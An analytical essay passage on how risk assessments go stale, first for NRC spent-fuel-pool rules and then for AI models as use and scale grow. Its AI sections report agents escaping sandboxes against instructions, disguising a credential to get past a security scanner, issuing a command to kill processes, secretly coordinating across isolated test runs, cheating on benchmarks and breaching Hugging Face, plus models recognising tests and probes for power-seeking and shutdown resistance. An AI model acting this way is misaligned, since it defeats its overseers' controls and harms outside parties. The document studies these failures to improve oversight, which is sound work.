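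The NRC gave two further reasons for closing the issue. Pools had large safety margins in their design and construction, and the risk from them was no greater than the risk of reactor core damage from a similarly severe earthquake. Making the pools safer would therefore leave a comparable risk from the reactors.

I find that last argument weak. If two risks are about equal, removing one halves the total. The comparison does show that pools were not an unusually dangerous part of the plant, which is relevant to whether the public was already adequately protected. The cost estimate was the better argument about improvements beyond that level.

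### Three rounds of new questions

The issue arose again when the NRC began to write rules for plants that had shut down permanently. Such plants may keep fuel in their pools for years, so the agency wanted to know how old the fuel had to be before it could no longer catch fire. *Technical Study of Spent Fuel Pool Accident Risk* (Collins and Hubbard, 2001) could not give an age that would be safe at every plant. Cooling depends on the arrangement of the fuel and racks, and an earthquake or a dropped cask could change that arrangement unpredictably.

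The attacks of September 2001 then raised the possibility that someone would drain a pool deliberately. In 2006 a National Academies committee said that the NRC might find it prudent to move fuel into dry casks earlier at some plants, depending on how vulnerable each one was. Dry casks are sealed containers cooled by air. Operators already used them, but typically moved only enough fuel to make room in the pool for the next refuelling.

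In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its spent fuel pools survived, but the one at Unit 4 held a lot of recently discharged fuel, and people feared that it might drain. A year later the NRC ordered American operators to install instruments that show a pool's water level from a distance, and to prepare ways of cooling the pools without mains or emergency AC power. It left the question of moving fuel into casks sooner for further study, which led to the 2014 decision.

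### The Spent Fuel Pool Study

In *Consequence Study of a Beyond-Design-Basis Earthquake Affecting the Spent Fuel Pool* (NUREG-2161, usually called the Spent Fuel Pool Study), Barto, Chang and colleagues (2014) examined Unit 3 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a reactor similar to those at Fukushima. They chose an earthquake that shakes the ground at about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which is stronger than the largest one reasonably expected at the plant. One that strong would occur about once in 60,000 years.

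The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* compared two ways of filling the pool. In dense storage, the pool held 3,055 fuel assemblies, and four older, cooler assemblies surrounded each hot one. In sparse storage, operators had moved everything older than five years into casks and left the racks in place. For each arrangement, the researchers modelled three sizes of leak, five phases of the refuelling cycle, and emergency water that either worked or failed.

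An earthquake of this size had about a 10 percent chance of making the pool leak. Even then, the fuel was hot enough to release radioactive material within three days only in the first 60 days after the reactor shut down for refuelling, or about 8 percent of the cycle. With these and smaller factors combined, the chance of a release without emergency water was 0.69 percent:

1.7 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0069 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per year

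A release would occur at one pool about once in 8 million years. Sparse storage made the average release far smaller, but it didn't make a release less likely.

| Average result if a release occurs | Dense, no emergency water | Sparse, no emergency water | Either arrangement, with emergency water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency per year | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Caesium-137 released, million curies | 8.8 | 0.11 | 0.26 dense, 0.19 sparse |
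| Public dose within 1,000 miles, person-rem | 35 million | 2.7 million | 4.7 million |
| Land evacuated, square miles | 9,400 | 170 | 230 |
| People displaced long-term | 4.1 million | 81,000 | 120,000 |
| Chance of fatal cancer for a person within 10 miles | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,900 |

Emergency water made a release about 19 times less likely, but it could make any release that still occurred somewhat larger. For comparison, the reactor accidents at Fukushima released 0.2 to 0.8 million curies of caesium-137 into the air and forced about 88,000 people to leave.

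The worst scenarios began with small leaks. When some water stays in the pool, it can boil, and the steam reacts with the hot cladding to produce hydrogen. In two of the seven dense-storage scenarios that led to a release, the hydrogen ignited, and the pool lost 17 percent of its caesium in one and 42 percent in the other. In the remaining five, the loss was below 2 percent. None of the sparse-storage scenarios involved burning hydrogen.

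These results partly resolve the question the NRC left open in 1983, when it assumed that a fire would always spread through the whole pool. The expected dose for dense storage is now about 4 person-rem per year, less than a quarter of the 18.3 estimated in 1983, even though the average release exposes the public to almost five times as much radiation. The comparison is rough because the newer figure covers one plant and one size of earthquake and includes people up to 1,000 miles away.

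### Would moving the fuel be worth it?

In November 2013 the NRC staff extended the analysis to 94 pools across the country. They compared existing practice with a requirement to move all fuel older than five years into casks, starting in 2014.

To decide whether the gain in safety would be substantial, they used two goals that the agency had set for reactor accidents in 1986. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying promptly in an accident, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. The model predicted no prompt deaths from radiation. For cancer, the limit works out at 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year within 10 miles. The staff multiplied a deliberately high frequency of fuel damage by the cancer risk from the Peach Bottom study:

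3.46 × 10⁻⁵ × 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year

This is less than 1 percent of the limit, so the staff concluded that moving the fuel could bring only a minor improvement.

The margin is wide because the goal is lenient for pools. At the same cancer risk per release, a pool would reach the limit only if it released radioactive material about once every 240 years. If all 94 pools released material at that rate, the country would have a release roughly every two and a half years, and each could displace millions of people. No regulator would tolerate that. The goal is so lenient because the model assumes that people leave contaminated areas before they receive a large dose, and because the goal doesn't count losing a home as harm. The staff acknowledged that a pool fire could contaminate more land than a reactor accident and give the population a higher total dose.

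The NRC would normally stop after such a result, but the staff also compared costs and benefits to give the commissioners more information. They counted harm within 50 miles of the plant, valued each avoided person-rem at the agency's standard $2,000, and discounted future costs and benefits by 7 percent a year. On these assumptions, the requirement's costs exceeded its benefits for every group of pools.

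The staff chose several other assumptions that favoured moving the fuel. They assumed that emergency water always failed with dense storage and always worked with sparse storage, left out the cost and risk of handling extra casks, and gave no credit for the equipment ordered after Fukushima. NRC minutes show that three members of a review committee questioned why the staff assumed working emergency water for only one of the two arrangements. At Peach Bottom, working emergency water would remove most of the difference between the two arrangements, because releases would be rarer and much smaller.

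### The vote in 2014

On 23 May 2014 the commissioners decided that the staff should pursue no further generic assessments of moving fuel to casks early (Bavol, 2014, *Staff Requirements*). The vote was four to one (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks*).

William Magwood voted with the majority but called the staff's findings "not wholly unassailable". He thought it reasonable to question the cost-benefit analysis, because a pool fire could affect a wider area than the reactor accidents for which the staff had designed their method.

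Chairman Macfarlane cast the dissenting vote, writing in *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030* that the staff had not given her enough information to decide. She objected that they had considered only earthquakes. That is true of the Peach Bottom study. The national analysis also covered dropped casks, power failures, fires, accidental aircraft impacts and several other causes, but neither study included deliberate attacks.

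Macfarlane's criticism of the choice of remedies is stronger. The staff had fully analysed only one, which was expensive and had to be finished within about five years. She doubted that the industry could move so much fuel in that time and wanted the staff to consider ten years, which might require fewer extra casks. She also suggested making operators spread out the hottest fuel as soon as it entered the pool. The existing rules gave them some time to do this, although fuel is most likely to ignite in the first one to three months.

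The staff had noticed that surrounding each hot assembly with eight cooler ones, instead of four, might bring benefits similar to those of sparse storage at much lower cost. An NRC employee who filed a formal objection argued that the agency should have evaluated such alternatives. The commissioners asked the staff to explain why the arrangement would not be a substantial improvement and to tell operators about any advantage it had. Peach Bottom already used it. Operators could adopt it voluntarily, but no new rule would require them to.

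The decision also removed a possible trigger for a later review. After Fukushima, the NRC had told plants to re-examine their earthquake hazards, which included checking the spent fuel pool. Since the commissioners now considered the pool question resolved for all American plants, they asked whether the staff could drop that check. But the earthquake analysis had covered only plants in the central and eastern United States, so I think the NRC should have kept the check at least for western plants.

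### Sabotage, distance and the price of a dose

The National Academies reviewed both analyses in 2016 and called them valuable, but of limited use for judging the risks of storing fuel. The review committee wanted a fuller risk assessment before any decision to move fuel to casks early. It did not recommend the move because it considered that a policy choice for the NRC.

Its main objection was that the staff had left out sabotage. The staff argued that security did not belong in the analysis because security rules already gave high assurance of protection. The National Academies replied that the staff had provided no technical analysis to support this claim. They also found the staff's reasoning inconsistent, because the staff had assumed that the required emergency water could fail but not that the required security could.

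Timing makes the omission more serious. An earthquake has only about an 8 percent chance of striking during the weeks when the fuel is hot enough to release radioactive material within three days. An attacker who knows the refuelling schedule can choose those weeks, which eliminates the twelvefold reduction in risk that the Peach Bottom study relied on. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such attacks would occur. Macfarlane agreed that analysts can't estimate security risks in the same way as accident risks, and concluded that regulators should favour measures that reduce the danger regardless of what drains the pool. The National Academies proposed asking experts with security clearance to judge the likelihood of different attacks.

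The main calculation counted harm only within 50 miles of the plant, an area of about 7,850 square miles. The NRC's own model predicted that an average release from the dense pool at Peach Bottom would require evacuating 9,400 square miles, so the calculation left out some of the harm the model predicted.

The price of $2,000 per person-rem was also out of date. The staff were already reconsidering it, and they tested a price of $4,000 that reflected newer estimates of the value of preventing a death and of the cancer risk from radiation. The table shows the results of both changes together, in millions of 2012 dollars. A minus sign means that the cost of moving the fuel exceeded the benefit.

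| Type of pool | Number of pools | 50 miles, $2,000, discounted at 7% | Beyond 50 miles, $4,000, discounted at 7% | Beyond 50 miles, $4,000, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older boiling-water reactors, one pool each | 31 | −45 | −15 | +0.2 |
| Pressurised-water and newer boiling-water reactors, one pool each | 49 | −45 | −12 | +8 |
| AP1000, a new reactor design | 4 | −12 | +7 | +21 |
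| Pools shared by two reactors | 10 | −39 | +6 | +28 |

Averaged over the 94 pools, the loss in the original calculation is about $43 million. The National Academies calculated that the benefits were about 13 percent of the costs, which implies a cost of about $50 million and a benefit of about $6.7 million. Changing the boundary and the price multiplied the benefit by 5.9:

original assumptions: 6.7 − 50 ≈ −$43 million

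wider boundary and higher price: 6.7 × 5.9 − 50 ≈ −$10 million

The benefit rises from 13 to about 80 percent of the cost. Most of the increase comes from the wider boundary, which must account for a factor of about three or more, because doubling the price of a dose can at most double the benefit.

Lowering the discount rate to 3 percent then makes the requirement worthwhile for every group. The rate matters because a fire could happen at any time over several decades, while operators would have to buy most of the casks early. Preventing $1 million of damage 20 years from now is worth about $260,000 today at 7 percent and $550,000 at 3 percent.

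The staff had published these alternative results themselves. They defended the original calculation as cautious enough overall for a national decision, and said that even where the benefits exceeded the costs, the safety gain was limited when measured against the agency's health goals. This applies the backfit test correctly, since the test requires a substantial improvement in safety as well as benefits that justify the costs. But the decision then depends on those health goals, which a pool could meet even if it released radioactive material once every 240 years.

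The National Academies also objected that the analysis ignored the distress of losing a home or fearing radiation. Ten years after the Three Mile Island accident, women who had lived nearby still worried more about their health, although the plant had released little radioactive material. The staff had followed government guidance on which effects to count, and many of the omitted effects are hard to express in money. The committee suggested that the NRC could at least describe them, or use the number of people displaced as a rough measure.

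Another problem was that the staff used deliberately pessimistic inputs instead of estimates with a stated range of error. They wanted their figures to cover all the different pools in the country and to overstate the benefit of moving the fuel, but readers can't tell how far the result is from the most likely value. The staff also varied most assumptions one at a time, which can miss important combinations.

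Some of the committee's additions could weaken the case for moving fuel, because casks have risks of their own and loading them exposes workers to radiation. So the evidence doesn't show that the NRC should have required the transfer. But it does undermine the decision to stop studying the question, since reasonable changes to three assumptions reversed the cost-benefit result and the staff had barely examined the cheaper remedies.

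### Changes proposed in 2026

The backfit test is still in force. The Code of Federal Regulations dates the test's last amendment to July 2024, and the text current on 17 July 2026 contains the three questions described above.

The NRC certifies some standard reactor designs in advance, so that companies can build them without another review of the whole design. Increasing standardisation is one of the grounds on which the agency can now change a certified design or order an individual plant to depart from it. *Annual Report on the Review Activities of the Committee* (King, 2026) describes a proposal to remove that ground. The proposal resulted from a May 2025 presidential order that told the NRC to reform its rules. Staff sent it to the commissioners in February 2026 as part of a larger package on reactor licensing, and the commissioners responded with instructions in May. In August, King,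 the NRC's executive director for operations, still called the changes proposed.

Removing standardisation as a ground would have little effect on cases where a risk assessment is outdated, because the NRC can seek to make plants more alike even when no risk has changed.

The same proposal would make it easier for companies to change a certified design while building a plant. This could matter more, because each change can move the finished plant away from the design the NRC approved. Whether that weakens safety depends on which changes would still need the agency's approval.

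## How use and scale outgrow an AI model's pre-release assessment

A reactor operator has to document a modification even if it doesn't need the NRC's approval, but the use of an AI model can change without any paperwork because customers decide what to do with it. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks, and other companies build it into products that its developer may never see. Before release, the developer tests the model and judges its risk. Like any other risk assessment, this pre-release assessment has study conditions, and customers can depart from them within days.

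### What a system card covers

Developers usually summarise the assessment in a public document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. It reports on their capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and describes the safeguards and OpenAI's internal use of the models.

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or, at the more serious level, Critical. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and Astra also reached High in self-improvement.

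Ratings like these draw on many tests. For each one, testers choose how many queries to run, which tools the model can use, how long a task lasts, whether copies of the model can interact, and whether the safeguards are on.

For its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Each agent gets a separate computing environment with limited internet access. OpenAI switches off the classifiers that block high-risk requests in its products to find out the most a model can do. The risk to the public depends on both that ability and how well the safeguards work.

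Tests run with the safeguards on have a different weakness, because their results apply only where the same safeguards are present. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on its own website than through the programming interface that other companies use. The website gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that include safety rules, while the testers used the programming interface without a system prompt. A customer who builds a product without equivalent instructions can't rely on the better result.

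The length of a test matters too. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A user can start with harmless questions and gradually change the context. Developers already run some longer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes mental-health tests with simulated users and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) that take several turns.

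All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did, according to thezvi's quotations from the card. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is too low even for the conditions the testers chose, and the assessment is wrong from the start.

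### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test queries and the model gives no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p and the queries are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

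If an AI model failed on more than 0.3 percent of queries, a test of 1,000 queries would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. A test with no failures therefore suggests a rate of 0.3 percent or lower, but at 0.3 percent, a billion queries would produce 3 million failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test alone can't show that.

For large test sets, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

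| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day.

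The calculation also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of real ones. Developers often choose harder queries, and a clean result on 1,000 hard queries is better evidence than one on 1,000 ordinary queries, but nobody can say how much better without knowing how much harder the hard queries are. If people start asking for different things after release, the 0.3 percent limit no longer applies to their queries. Kaplan and Garrick's estimate for unlisted accidents, which relied on years of operation without one, has the same limitation.

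### Forecasting failures from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to get more information from the same number of queries. A standard test takes one answer to each query and records whether it is harmful. But a model's answers vary, so a query it refuses in the test might still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It varies greatly between queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest probabilities.

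The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
2. Pick out the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line that relates how rare a query is to how likely it is to elicit the behaviour.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

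Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Among n queries, the worst should then be somewhere near Q(n). The researchers convert Q(n) to a score, −log(−log Q(n)), and find that among the worst queries this score rises in roughly a straight line as log n rises. That is the same as

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that the analyst gets from the fitted line. The theoretical support comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

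In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and the worst of the 1,000 reaches 1 in 10^4. The exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as n grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000. According to the formula, each further tenfold increase in n lowers the exponent by a third of its current value.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
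|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the developer had taken one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, it would almost certainly have found no problem. But according to the forecast, among a million users, someone will probably find a wording that works about once in 15 attempts.

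The worst query is only part of the risk. If people send n queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is one query's elicitation probability. The researchers found that this total can be high even when no single query is very likely to succeed, because many small chances add up.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write many queries designed to elicit instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would elicit such instructions, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying them, all from 2024.

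The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low, which gives false reassurance, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

These are good results for such a hard problem, but the misses could be very large. The average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 powers of ten. If 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The absolute errors stayed small because most of the probabilities were tiny, but a developer who needs to know whether to expect one failure or 1,000 would want a tighter estimate.

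The researchers also tried the method on harmful choices that a model might make without a malicious user. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The method's worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

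The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The researchers expect the trend to hold that far, but nobody has checked. They also did not study what happens when the queries change, as they do when a determined attacker revises them after every refusal. The method therefore handles growth in volume well, because the old assessment can be updated with a larger number of queries, but changes in practice require other tests.

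It could also trigger a new assessment after release. The researchers suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. A developer could decide in advance what value would require reassessment.

### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare. With more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society.

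These figures count people in distress, most of whom may have received a good answer. The figures are also uncertain. OpenAI compares the measurement problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A random sample would be a poor way to study these users before release. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen weekly users include nobody with signs of psychosis or mania is

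(1 − 0.0007)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

OpenAI therefore builds test sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to produce a bad answer. On the set about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 at 91 percent compliance with OpenAI's guidelines. Such scores can be used to rank two models, but applying the remaining 9 percent to 1.2 million people would not show how many the model will harm, because ordinary conversations are easier.

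OpenAI had long tested how new models respond on suicide and self-harm. It did not add emotional reliance on AI and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases until this update. It estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, equal to the share that showed explicit suicidal indicators. A standard assessment that did not test for emotional reliance would have missed the problem no matter how many queries it contained.

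### From conversations to long tasks

In an ordinary chat, a person reads each answer before asking the next question. An agent may work for hours with nobody watching, and it can act on a mistake many times before anyone sees it. If each step has a chance q of going seriously wrong, the chance of at least one such error in s steps is

1 − (1 − q)ˢ

If q is 0.1 percent, the probability is about 1 percent for a ten-step chat and 63 percent for a 1,000-step task. The formula treats the steps as independent and equally risky. This understates the risk of long tasks, because an agent that meets an obstacle at step 400 may spend the next 600 steps trying to get past it.

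METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

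The time horizon measures success rather than safety, but it shows how quickly an assumption about task length can become outdated. The measurement can become outdated too, because once a model's time horizon passes 16 hours, METR needs longer tasks to tell how far past it is.

OpenAI encountered a safety problem of this kind in 2026 with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's first internal use, which was limited and monitored.

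In one case, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method.

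Earlier models gave up on the public submission when the sandbox blocked them. People designing a test around those models would have had little reason to measure what happens after an hour of further attempts.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a password-like credential to get past, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's controls judged actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself. The company also found its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which a short test can't reveal.

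OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company then restored limited access. On 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access was restored.

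This is a good example of reopening an assessment early, while few people were using the model. The evidence that the fix worked is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate what failure rate a few clean weeks would support. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried, without a good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments. Someone assessing the same model for use in a hospital might rate both as more severe.

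### Many agents at once

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were running under reduced safeguards. Tens of thousands of agents took part, and each was supposed to work in isolation.

Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

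Many of the agents had tasks that flaws in the benchmark made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

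A test of one agent at a time could have shown that a model tends to cheat on an impossible task, or that it can break into a computer system. It could not have shown what the agents did once they were in contact:

- **Division of work.** One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it.
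- **Sacrifice for the group.** Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. Others recruited volunteers, especially agents with little budget left. In a test of one agent, a run like this would look like an ordinary failure.
- **Spread.** Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it.

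The last figure means that the agents' decisions to join weren't independent, so multiplying one agent's risk by the number of agents gives the wrong total. It doesn't mean that nine in ten copies of the model would attack a company. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of all those launched, and they found the board mostly because they were already looking for a way to cheat. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of agents, from one pair with two agents to 719,400 with 1,200. Like the fire that could spread between closely spaced tanks, a joint attack was a new scenario that a study of separate units could not include.

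METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because some of it was a distraction and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigation was also limited to three researchers working for six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

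All this happened in a test, with a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Those are fair reasons not to assume that ordinary customers will see similar incidents. They are less reassuring about pre-release assessment, because the test was meant to be isolated, and the isolation failed without the people in charge realising. The testing itself had become a hazard that needed its own risk assessment.

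OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in May, and late that month an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of the service. It tightened access and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know how significant the message board was.

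Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. As with the close encounters near Reagan airport, different people had different parts of the evidence. A rule requiring a new assessment after any contact between supposedly isolated agents would have applied in May, without requiring anyone to predict an attack on another company.

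The effects also reached other developers' assessments. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned behaviour causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Neither rating has a number attached, so it is hard to say how large the change was.

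### Evidence from older models

An assessment can also become outdated because its evidence comes from older models. A common worry is that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

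Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have reduced the chance of success.

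Too few people succeeded for a trial of this size to reliably detect a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

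Participants in the trial used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with the safety classifiers off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial's last weeks. More than a year later, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry. Users have changed as well. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People with more practice, or with software that guides them through the work, might get much more from the same model.

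Nothing suggests that the trial's result was wrong for the models and people it studied, and it probably rules out a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models on a typical task. It also shows that high scores on written biology tests did not translate directly into success in the lab. The internet-only group's results don't depend on the AI models, so a new trial could use them to plan a better sample size. The detailed records of where people got stuck are also useful, because the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even though few people finished.

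The trial can't show how much a current model would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. A developer who cited it in late 2026 as evidence that a new model is safe would be doing what the NRC did when it applied its 2013 environmental study to years of operation that the study did not cover.

### Can wide use make a model safer?

Growth in use also gives a developer information that it can use to reduce the risk of each query. OpenAI makes this argument in its account of the long-running model. It says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it prefers to start with limited access, watch closely, fix problems and then expand. Its October 2026 card includes a test based on cases that users had flagged.

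The figures on distressed users support this view. OpenAI estimates that its update reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the topic. If the failure rate falls by 65 percent, use can grow almost threefold before the total number of failures returns to its old level, and if it falls by 80 percent, use can grow fivefold. Below those limits, a regulator that looked only at the number of users would think the danger was growing even though the expected harm had fallen.

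These are the company's own estimates, measured against its own guidelines. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of their ratings. They found that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers, which is still a substantial improvement. But before the update, many people had used the previous GPT-5, which an automated grader scored at only 27 percent on difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, compared with 92 percent for the updated version.

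Learning from use works best when failures are frequent and each one does limited harm. Suppose a model fails once in a million sessions. A trial release of 10,000 sessions has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 3 million sessions, and by then the developer should expect three failures. That is acceptable when the failure is a rude answer, but when it is help with a biological weapon, the first failure could be the disaster that the assessment was supposed to prevent. For such risks, developers have to rely on tests, forecasts and safeguards that don't depend on a failure happening first.

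Usage data also apply only to the model that people were using, and developers replace their models often. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor and adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests. A long record of safe use with the previous model would not have revealed this decline.

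## Reassessment rules for AI in medical devices and driverless cars

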